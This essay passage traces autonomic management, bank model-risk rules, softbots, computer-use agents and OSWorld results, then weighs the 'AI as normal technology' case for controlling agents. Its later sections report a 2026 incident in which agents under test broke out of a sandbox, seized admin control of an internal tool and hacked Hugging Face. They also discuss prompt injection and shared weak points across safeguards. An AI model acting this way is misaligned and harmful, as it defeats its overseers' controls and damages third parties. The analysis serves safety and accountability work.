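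The building block was an *autonomic manager*, a program in charge of something else, such as a database or a server. It ran a loop with four stages, all drawing on a shared store of knowledge. For an online shop that has become slow, the stages might go like this:

1. **Monitor:** the manager records that pages now take four seconds to load.
2. **Analyse:** it finds that the database is short of memory.
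3. **Plan:** it works out that a reporting program can spare some until the evening.
4. **Execute:** it moves the memory and goes back to monitoring.

Kephart and Chess probably gave the closest early description of how general agents now use software, and the loop they described resembles the one in Codex. They expected software managers to negotiate with one another for services. They also thought people would hand over control in stages. The software would first gather information, then advise, and later act on low-level decisions by itself.

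They also expected that an autonomic system would reduce everyday human mistakes but magnify the effect of a mistake in the goal itself, and that administrators would struggle to trace the resulting behaviour back to its cause. Engineers would have to help people state goals correctly and also make systems behave reasonably when people stated them incorrectly. The article was a research agenda, so it offered no evidence that anyone could make systems behave reasonably in those cases.

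Google's Autopilot later put a narrow part of this plan into practice. A job in a Google data centre consists of many copies of a program, called tasks. Each task runs in a container, which is a sealed-off share of a machine. Google launched over two billion containers a week, and each needs a limit on processor time and memory. The system may slow down or kill a task if its limit is too low, so engineers tended to ask for far more than they needed.

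Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe how software took over the choice. It keeps a log of what each task uses. Programs called recommenders read the log and propose new limits, and another component passes these to the scheduler that runs the machines. One recommender relies on a moving window of past usage. Another runs many small models side by side and follows whichever has done best for that job. In outline, each small model picks the limit *L* with the lowest cost:

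$$C(L)=w_o\,o(L)+w_u\,u(L)+w_\Delta\,\Delta(L)$$

The term *o* counts recent readings above the limit, *u* counts those below it, and *Δ* is a penalty for any change to the limit. The weights express how much worse it is to give a task too little memory than too much. A refinery's cost function involves a similar trade-off.

Jobs managed by hand left 46% of the capacity under their limits unused, compared with 23% for jobs under Autopilot. At those rates, a task using 5.4 GB of memory would have a limit of 10 GB when managed by hand and about 7 GB under Autopilot. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten. The comparison is weakened by the fact that these were different sets of jobs, but Rzadca and colleagues also followed jobs that switched to Autopilot and found that their waste fell.

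By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of resource use across Google's machines. To persuade engineers to adopt it, Google showed them what Autopilot would have recommended before they signed up, and let teams supply their own recommenders. A later system predicted the peak use of whole machines, so that Google could safely promise jobs more capacity than a machine had. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reports that this added 10–16% to usable processor capacity in Google's data centres.

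Autopilot ran half of Google's computing, but it could change only the number of tasks and the limits on each. It could not rewrite a program, delete a database or email an engineer to ask for more machines. Its role was narrower than that of the managers IBM had imagined, which would pursue broad goals.

### How banks supervise their models

Banks developed the most formal system for overseeing learned decisions because their regulators pressed them to. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". It identified two sources of risk: a model may be wrong, or people may use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit.

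Each bank had to keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it had recently retired. In the version that the OCC (2011) sent to its banks, each entry was to give the model's purpose, its inputs and their sources, its outputs and their intended use, and any restrictions. It was also to name the people responsible and record how long the model should remain valid.

Validation was normally to be done by people with no stake in the result. They examined the model's design and the data behind it, monitored the model in use to see whether products, customers or markets had changed, and compared its outputs with what happened. The regulators wanted every model reviewed at least once a year.

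The usual example of the third part is value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank might lose in a day. If a bank sets the figure so that losses should exceed it on 1% of days, it can expect about two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. Ten would be very unlikely by chance, so the bank would look for a fault in the model. Even with three, the validators would check whether they came close together, since that may mean the model adjusts too slowly to a crisis.

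The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a third federal regulator's version of the same text, told banks to track when staff overruled a model and how those decisions turned out. If staff overrule a model often, or usually improve on it when they do, the model probably needs rebuilding.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main ideas but gives each bank more discretion. It drops the yearly minimum for reviews and ties the effort to a model's importance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

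A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a neural network that scores card fraud. For an agent that answers customers or moves money, the agencies tell the bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls. They promised to ask the industry for information about such systems but had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

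The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence in general. The framework ranks systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency people transfer to them and the degree of human oversight, and gives less weight to how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

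Under the OCC's framework, a bank may document an agent's purpose, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and what actions it can take. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that none of this is binding on banks. It also reports that examiners may treat some older model-risk principles as useful for agents, with testing adapted to systems that can give different answers to the same question or that suppliers keep updating.

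### What the checks depend on

The older safeguards all assume that a system produces one fixed kind of output, which people can later compare with an outcome. The comparison was never complete, even for narrow systems:

| Output | Later outcome | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score for a payment | The cardholder disputes the payment or doesn't | Whether a declined payment was genuine |
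| Probability of a click | The user clicks or doesn't | Whether users would have clicked on advertisements they never saw |
| Memory limit for a task | The memory the task uses | How much a killed task would have gone on to use |
| Estimate of a bank's daily loss | The day's actual loss | How the model would do in a crisis of a new kind |

Still, each of these systems makes the same sort of decision thousands or billions of times, so errors show up as a pattern. The invoice agent takes varied steps, such as writing to a supplier or changing a bank account number. Each step has a result, but the results are of different kinds, and there may be no similar case to compare it with. The 2011 definition already excluded methods without a numerical output, which banks were told to control rigorously by other means.

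A general agent is a substantive change for back-testing, and it also fits poorly in an inventory that lists a model's fixed inputs and outputs. Limits on actions carry over much better. A payment cap of £20,000 a day will hold for an agent as it would for a bidding system, provided that other software enforces it and the agent has no other way to make payments.

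## From desktop assistants to agents that operate any software

Banks and advertisers controlled their learned systems partly by giving each one a single kind of output. Some researchers wanted software that could use a computer much as an office assistant does, with whatever programs the job needed. From the early 1990s until about 2022, their attempts worked only on software that someone had prepared in advance.

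### The softbot

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a "software robot" built at the University of Washington. The user gave it a goal, and it chose which Unix commands and internet services to run and in what order. One example is a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University.

The user filled in a form, which was translated into formal logic. The softbot then ran a command that looked up every Mitchell at CMU, and asked the user to choose if there were several. To work out how to find Mitchell's email address, a planner searched a library of action models, each listing what a command needed and what it would achieve. For instance, netfind, a directory service, needed a person's name and either a city or an institution. If the softbot didn't have the institution, finding it became a new goal, and the softbot might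 search a bibliographic database for a report the person had written. When a step failed, it went back and tried another route.

This method came with a guarantee. If the action models were correct, any plan the planner produced would achieve the goal.

But people had to write the softbot's models of the internet, which Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, put at about 30% of its code. The planner also needed extensive hand-written rules to steer its search, and the softbot rarely ran for more than a few days without a reboot. It could use structured services such as stock quotes and parcel tracking, but it couldn't read ordinary documents. Meanwhile, people were filling the web with pages laid out for human readers, and they redesigned those pages whenever they liked.

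### Two constraints on harm

A plan can achieve its goal and still do damage. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and they tried to turn part of that rule into something a planner could check.

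Their stronger constraint is called *dont-disturb*. Let *W*₀ be the state of the computer before the plan starts and *W*ⱼ its state after action *j*. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every object *x*,

$$W_0\models C(x)\;\Rightarrow\;W_j\models C(x)\qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,n$$

Under dont-disturb, if condition *C* is true of something at the start, it must stay true after every action. If *C* is "*x* is on a backup tape or *x* still exists", deleting paper.tex would break the constraint unless the tape held a copy. The planner checks for this before it adds the deletion to a plan. It can archive the file first or look for another way to free space. If neither works, it must refuse the request, because dont-disturb takes priority over the user's orders.

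The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only to the state at the end of the plan, and the user's goal outranks it. An agent that decompresses a file to print it should compress it again afterwards, unless the user asked for a decompressed file.

Both constraints depend on complete action models. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the computer, that nothing else was changing it, and that every action had predictable effects, but few shared computers meet these conditions.

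Writing a condition that covers what the user cares about is also hard. Under the tape rule, an agent could empty paper.tex without violating the constraint, because the file would still exist. A rule against changing any file would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from ever editing a document. Some tasks legitimately use things up, and Weld and Etzioni pointed out that finding the least wasteful plan might mean examining every possible one. They called their paper a "call to arms" and left these problems open. When they described the softbot that year, nobody had yet implemented the constraints.

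The change is substantive for this check, because general agents lack the action models it relies on. Nobody has written down, in logic, what each button on each website does, so software cannot test a whole plan against a constraint before the agent starts. Weld and Etzioni also expected tidying up to be easy because most software commands have an inverse, such as recompressing a file after uncompressing it. But some actions that agents take, such as emailing a customer, cannot be undone.

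### Assistants that learned by watching

Pattie Maes's group at MIT tried to avoid writing so much knowledge by hand. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes assistants for email and calendars that watched the user and stored each situation with the action the user took. When a new message arrived, the assistant compared its sender, subject keywords and other features with the stored cases. It then predicted an action from the closest matches, for example the closest five, and calculated a confidence level for the prediction.

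The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. Suppose the "tell-me" threshold for accepting a meeting was 0.4 and the "do-it" threshold was 0.8. At a confidence of 0.6, the assistant would suggest accepting. At 0.9, it would accept without asking and add this to a report the user could read later. Maes and Kozierok noted that a user might set a higher do-it threshold for actions harder to reverse.

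Seven calendar assistants, tested with simulated users, became more confident in their correct predictions and less confident in their wrong ones. But an assistant could learn only from repetition, and it could not carry out a task its user had never done. Its developers still had to choose the features it compared. They also wrote the mail and calendar programs from scratch, because an assistant could not easily connect to existing ones.

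### Delegation or direct control

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Maes debated whether people should use such agents at all. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and see the result at once.

Shneiderman wanted users to understand the display, predict what the system would do and take responsibility for the result. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases on which unexpected lines turned out to be groups arrested in the same drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person would notice at a glance. He also objected to calling software intelligent or autonomous, because this suggested that the computer was responsible for failures that programmers or operators had caused.

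Maes answered that the web was too large and changeable to put on one screen, and that most of its users would have no training. People already delegate when they have too much to do. She was happy to let a mechanic choose how to fix her car, as long as the job was done well enough.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said that agents should complement good interfaces and that users must be able to understand and overrule the agents. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt in ways users didn't see, as long as its visible behaviour stayed predictable.

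When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had deliberately chosen applications where mistakes, such as recommending the wrong web page, would do little harm. She thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Her case for delegation was therefore narrower than the one companies now make for agents that handle payments and customer records. Shneiderman's demand for predictability applies more strongly to these agents than to hers.

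### Robotic process automation

Businesses adopted a much simpler way to operate other people's software, called robotic process automation. A developer records or lays out a series of clicks and keystrokes and adds rules such as "if the amount is over £10,000, send it to a manager". The automation then repeats these steps through the same screens a clerk would use. This suited banks and insurers with old systems that other programs could not connect to in any other way. UiPath, one of the largest suppliers, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021.

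Suppose a software robot enters invoices in an accounting program. For each step, it stores a description of what to click, including the window's title, the button's name and its place in the layout. If an update changes "Submit" to "Save and continue", the robot may find no match and stop. A robot that stores screen positions instead will click whatever is now at that position. Developers can write looser descriptions, but the robot has no information about what the button is for, so somebody has to repair the robot when those descriptions fail.

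When an update changes a screen and the robot stops, the stoppage is a nuisance but also an accidental safeguard, because a person has to look at the new screen before work continues. A general agent can read "Save and continue", infer what the button does and carry on, which is usually what the company wants. But if the update also made the button release a payment, the agent might press it where the robot would have stopped. A company that relied on those stops now has to add a deliberate check.

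### What language models supplied

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including manuals, program code and discussions of error messages. This training gave agents built on them three abilities that earlier systems mostly lacked. They could interpret an interface without being given a description of it, and agents whose models were also trained on images could do so from a screenshot. They could write a short program when no existing tool did the job. And when a command failed, they could read the error message and try something else.

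In return, agents gave up the softbot planner's ability to show that a plan followed from its models. A language model produces a likely next step, and the harness runs that step to test whether it works.

In early 2023, researchers at Meta published Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools while generating text. That March, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plug-ins. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released the same month, gave GPT-4 a goal, had it list its own tasks, and fed the results back to it in a loop. It attracted much attention but often repeated itself or strayed from its task.

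Agents are more likely to fail at longer tasks because errors accumulate. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the agent repairs no mistakes, a 30-step task succeeds only about 21% of the time. Agents therefore needed both to make fewer mistakes at each step and to notice and undo the ones they made.

### Two ways into other software

In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer through its screen, an ability the company called computer use. The model runs in the usual agent loop, except that at each step the harness sends it a screenshot and it replies with an action, such as clicking at a given position or typing text. In principle this works with any program a person can use.

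A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to services directly. The owner of a service runs a small program called a server, which lists the tools, describes in ordinary language what each one does, and specifies the inputs it accepts. The harness adds this list to the model's prompt and passes the model's tool requests to the server. Connecting ten agents to fifty services would take 500 connectors if each pairing needed its own, but a shared format reduces this to 60, one for each agent and each service. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025.

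An MCP tool description does a similar job to the softbot's model of netfind, but it is written in prose, so no planner can check a plan against it. Because the description is in the same prompt as the user's request, it can also be used for prompt injection, where an agent treats text it reads as an instruction.

Companies have used both routes. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, in January 2025, and coding agents such as Claude Code followed that year. TechRadar notes that computer use could spare businesses from building special connectors for many tasks. But a connector is a convenient place to restrict what an agent can do, while an agent using a person's logged-in screen can press any button that the person could.

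### Scores on OSWorld

The usual test of computer use is XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop software. It covers work with arbitrary applications, and a program checks the state of the computer after the agent finishes. In the original 2024 study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to Steel.dev, which tracks such results.

| Date | System | Tasks completed |
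|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | The model behind OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 combined | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, on the official board | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

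Agents reached the human figure at the end of 2025, when the combined system that Aigazine reported narrowly exceeded it. Future Humanism (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 exceeded it by a wider margin on its own. By June, R&D World (2026) listed several models with scores in the eighties. The last two rows come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

The comparison with people is approximate, because the 2026 scores are for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of the test, while the human figure comes from the original. But the gap is now too large for this difference to matter much. The more serious limitation is that the tasks are short. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

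XLANG Lab and its collaborators therefore built a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim expenses through an old web portal. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, check orders against email and bank records, and recover employee details from an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

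In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks, although it had scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified. It could usually operate the software. Agents more often failed because they forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. The softbot's designers had faced the problem of when to ask in 1994, and made it estimate the resources a search would take and question the user if the estimate was high.

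The 20.6% counts only tasks that an agent completed in full. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes this from the partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so an agent that missed one every time would have a partial score of 96% but complete no tasks. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%. In September, *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% for OpenAI's new model on the tasks that work without internet access, ahead of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. That is a large improvement in three months, but the new score isn't comparable to the similar human figure on the older test.

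Neither score is an estimate of how much office work agents can do. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, often after learning the software from tutorials. Which kind of score matters more depends on the job. A half-finished research summary may be useful, but an expense claim with one wrong amount may be worse than no claim at all.

### Agents in late 2026

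As of late 2026, agents fill in online forms, update customer records, organise calendars, draft emails, analyse data and build websites. They also write and install software, and test it by clicking through it. Commercial products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex do this kind of work, as does OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run themselves.

Speed has become a selling point. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra could work through spreadsheets and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for the company's previous model. Faster work leaves a person less time to check each step.

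Some of the changes address known weaknesses. In Codex, Astra can keep notes and search the earlier record of a long task, so it no longer has to rely only on a condensed version. It can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes assumptions about routine matters but is supposed to wait before doing anything consequential. This resembles Maes's two thresholds, but her users set the level for each action, whereas here the model judges which actions are consequential.

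Complex business work remains difficult for AI agents. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, up from its predecessor's 18.1%. At launch, OpenAI left Astra off by default for enterprise customers, whose administrators could enable it.

### What was promised and what people adopted

In 1995 Maes expected her mail agent to become a product within about two years, according to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. Fisher, writing in the business press, thought agents might change information processing as much as robots had changed manufacturing, though one of the early examples in his *Make way for intelligent agents* was a system that let employees look up their benefits by telephone or email. The company General Magic developed agents that could move between computers, but only if those computers ran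 its special software, and few did.

People mostly adopted agents that found or suggested things. Search engines became the most popular agents on the early web, in Etzioni and Weld's broad sense of the word, and Maes's company Firefly recommended music and films. Users still decided what to do with the results. They kept clicking through websites themselves for the next thirty years, although Etzioni and Weld had predicted that busy people would refuse to go online and would delegate the job.

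Suppliers of robotic process automation promised a "digital workforce", but companies used the software mainly for repetitive data transfers between systems. IBM's autonomic computing narrowed similarly, from the goal of self-managing systems to programs that adjust particular settings. The autonomous agents of 2023 were supposed to pursue almost any goal, but the first agents people used heavily were coding agents.

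Programming suits agents because a developer can test the agent's work before anyone depends on it and restore an earlier version if it is wrong. Maes, Weld and Etzioni would have recognised these reasons. Current products extend the same agents to email, purchases and customer records, where tests are scarcer and many mistakes cannot be undone.

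## The view that established engineering is enough

One response to agents that handle email and payments is to control them with methods engineers already use for other risky systems. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

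Their case on safety rests on four premises:

1. Harm arises when people deploy an AI system, not when they develop it.
2. The limits on a system's power can and should lie outside the system.
3. Suitable safeguards already exist, mostly in other branches of engineering.
4. The organisations that deploy AI have reasons to use them.

If all four hold, safety does not depend on first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's own choices match what its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they were less confident a year later.

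### Harm and deployment

Before a new model can affect many people, somebody must build a product with it, organisations must adopt the product, and their staff must change how they work. Each step gives people a chance to notice a problem. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself, whereas driverless cars took over two decades because engineers could expand each trial only as far as safety allowed.

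For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous misunderstandings to show up early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make an important decision.

Past accidents give this view some support. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the risk of harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many of the harmful systems had a single purpose. But that also means the finding is of little use for judging agents with large action spaces.

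In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used at least one unreleased model. Klonick points out in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover what laboratories do internally. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

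The premise can survive if giving a model under test tools and a network counts as a kind of deployment, since the model can harm outsiders only if it has some route to their systems. However, the original premise was also reassuring because slow adoption would leave time to respond. A laboratory test doesn't have to wait for adoption, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that criminals don't either.

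### Limits outside the model

The second premise separates capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A highly capable program that can only read one folder has little power. People who worry about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, and concentrate on limiting the power that AI systems have.

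They also say safety should not be left to the model's judgement, because the model often lacks the necessary context. Suppose an attacker asks a model for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The email could be marketing or phishing, and the model cannot tell which without seeing the attacker's other software. Access to the user's history and private data would help the model judge, but it would violate least privilege and give attackers more to steal. Email filters and browser warnings work without that access.

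The invoice agent from earlier likewise needs access to old emails, contracts and payment records to decide for itself whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. If a clerk must instead phone the supplier before any change of account, the agent needs no extra access.

But an agent may still be able to interfere with a limit outside the model. Unlike a chemical plant's separate shutdown system, an agent's limits are mostly software, such as logins, approval screens and logs, and some models are now good at finding flaws in software. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an alert at OpenAI revealed an administrator-level takeover of an internal tool the agents had been using.

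Adding more layers helps less than it seems to if they share a weak point. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails on one attempt in a hundred. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that all three trust the same login server, and an attempt to take over that server succeeds one time in a thousand. The chance of getting past everything is now at least one in a thousand, and a fourth safeguard that trusts the same server would barely change it.

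Security engineers would answer that the company should put the limit where the agent can't reach it. For example, the bank could enforce the daily payment cap, or the approval system could run on a separate machine with credentials the agent never holds. Jake Williams, a security researcher whom Klonick quotes, argues similarly about the OpenAI case that if a model escapes its sandbox, someone built the sandbox wrong.

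This answer works best for laboratory tests, many of which can run on machines with no outside connection. It works less well for commercial agents, because people want them connected to email and the web, and each connection is a possible way out.

### Safeguards that already exist

Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for two approaches that dominate discussion of AI control. One is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action. They expect this approval either to become rubber-stamping or to lose out to faster, less safe alternatives. They prefer the many methods in between. The table applies several of these, together with isolation, to the invoice agent.

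| Safeguard | What it does | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives a program only the access its task needs | It can draft payments but has no payroll login |
| Isolation | Keeps a program away from other machines | It opens attachments in a sandbox with no network |
| Audit | Checks performance before use and at intervals | An accountant examines 50 payments a month |
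| Circuit breaker | Stops operation at a preset threshold | Payments stop when the day's total reaches £20,000 |
| Fail-safe | Puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state | If the supplier database is down, invoices wait for a clerk |
| Reversible actions | Lets people undo a change | New bank details take effect after two days |

They add some newer ideas from AI safety research, such as having a second language model judge proposed actions or having simple, reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

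System safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, also offers a way to work out which safeguards a system needs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies one of its methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to AI. The method treats an organisation and its machines as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, ask how each command could be unsafe, and then look for the causes.

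For the command "release this payment", the third step gives four cases:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed, so a supplier goes unpaid.
- Someone gives it when it is dangerous, such as after a fraudster has changed the bank details.
- It comes at the wrong time, perhaps before the bank's fraud check has finished.
- It lasts too long, so the agent can still release payments after the job is done.

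Analysing these cases does not require an opinion about what the agent "wants". The analysis can also uncover faults in the surrounding organisation, such as letting a clerk approve payments without seeing the old bank details.

Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, doubts that such methods are enough. He argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it gains abilities that even its developers did not expect. It is hard to list the dangerous commands in advance if nobody knows what the system can do.

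Kapoor and Narayanan reply with an example from computer security. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders also adopted them, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. The precedent is fair but not entirely comforting. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the early internet let 15-year-olds bring down major shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

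By September 2026 they thought it plausible that agents would help attackers more than defenders. They still held that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but they now described the control of agents as an unsolved problem that needs research, usable tools and changes inside companies. This was a retreat from their earlier view that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

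### Incentives to use them

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected much of the incentive to control AI to come from the market, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main evidence was driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its driverless unit. Three companies are a small sample, but a link between safety and survival is plausible in an industry where crashes are public and easy to trace to the company responsible.

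They accept that markets fail when a company can leave others to bear the cost of its accidents, as happened with American steamboats in the nineteenth century. Regulation can stop companies from competing at the expense of safety by making them pay for the harm. They say this has not worked well for social media, where it is hard to trace social harms to a company's recommendation software, and both the companies and the regulators have done too little.

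The harm an agent causes can fall on its operator or on someone else. A company whose agent pays a fraudster loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. But when a laboratory's agents break into another company, that company bears the harm.

The evidence about laboratories is discouraging. New York Times reporters found that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that models were poorly monitored during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to a summary reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, researchers made a similar complaint to Huo (2026) about the leading companies in general. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos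 attributes the problem to competition, which gives a company little incentive to impose safety controls that its rivals don't have.

Kapoor and Narayanan now admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They propose making AI companies legally liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how the companies are run. These proposals are sensible, but they turn the fourth premise from a description of how companies behave into a plan for changing that behavior.

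The 2025 essay also contains a tension that the later one does not resolve. If competition eliminates human approval because approval is slow, it could also eliminate other safeguards that slow an agent down, including a two-day wait on new bank details.

### The critique of "rogue" AI

Heidy Khlaaf, a system-safety engineer who used to work at OpenAI and is now at the AI Now Institute, blames OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach. In an interview summarised by the institute, she said the company was "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the breach completely. She said that talk of a model's autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses this neglect and makes the product seem unstoppable.

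Klonick, a law professor, thinks this kind of talk leads to the wrong laws. A kill switch is the obvious remedy for an overly powerful machine, but if the problem is a company that lowered its own guardrails and exposed a third party to harm, the remedies are incident reports, independent audits of test environments and clear liability.

For a similar reason, Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with management's decisions. They count 64 days from the first warning signs at OpenAI to the shutdown of the last active copy of a model. After one alert, staff had decided that the test did not need to stop. They call such failures "AI model hazards", meaning conventional breakdowns in safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

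The choice of words also affects the engineering. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* compares two ways to specify an image system. A contract that asks for a system able to "see an apple" is hard to enforce, while one that states the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerable error is testable. Similarly, nobody can test a requirement that an agent must not "go rogue", but they can test a requirement that it may connect only to three named addresses and that any other attempt ends the session within a second.

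Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a separate, philosophical argument against the word in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They hold that language models continue a line of action already under way and cannot step back to ask whether it still makes sense. On this view, the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence, not a rebellion. Even if they are right, a break-in still harms its victim, and they agree that the systems pose risks.

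The engineers' critique is convincing about responsibility. A company chooses the tests, the permissions and the response to an alert, and it has a duty to choose well however the model behaves. The critique is less convincing as a reason to ignore the model's behaviour. Cappos says models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their training teaches them otherwise. Someone designing a pressure vessel needs to know how steel behaves under stress, without supposing that it has intentions. Someone designing a sandbox likewise needs to know what a model tends to do when it meets an obstacle.

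### Engineers and the "middle ground"

Kapoor and Narayanan present their 2026 essay as a middle ground between computer security and AI safety. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that the incidents were mainly a security matter. They agree with the AI safety community that technical and policy work is urgent, and credit it with keeping up pressure on companies. Unlike that community, they think additional money will do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

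Khlaaf is less conciliatory. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI laboratories and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established methods and terms with vague ones. Khlaaf and Myers West are particularly concerned about military uses, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of their 2025 analysis.

Khlaaf and Myers West's central concept is the risk threshold, the level of risk that a society is willing to accept from a technology. Nuclear engineers developed the first risk-threshold analyses during the Cold War. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 sets similar thresholds. At its second integrity level, a shutdown system that plants rarely need must fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. Khlaaf and Myers West want the large models behind AI agents to meet the established thresholds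 wherever they are used in safety-critical or defence systems.

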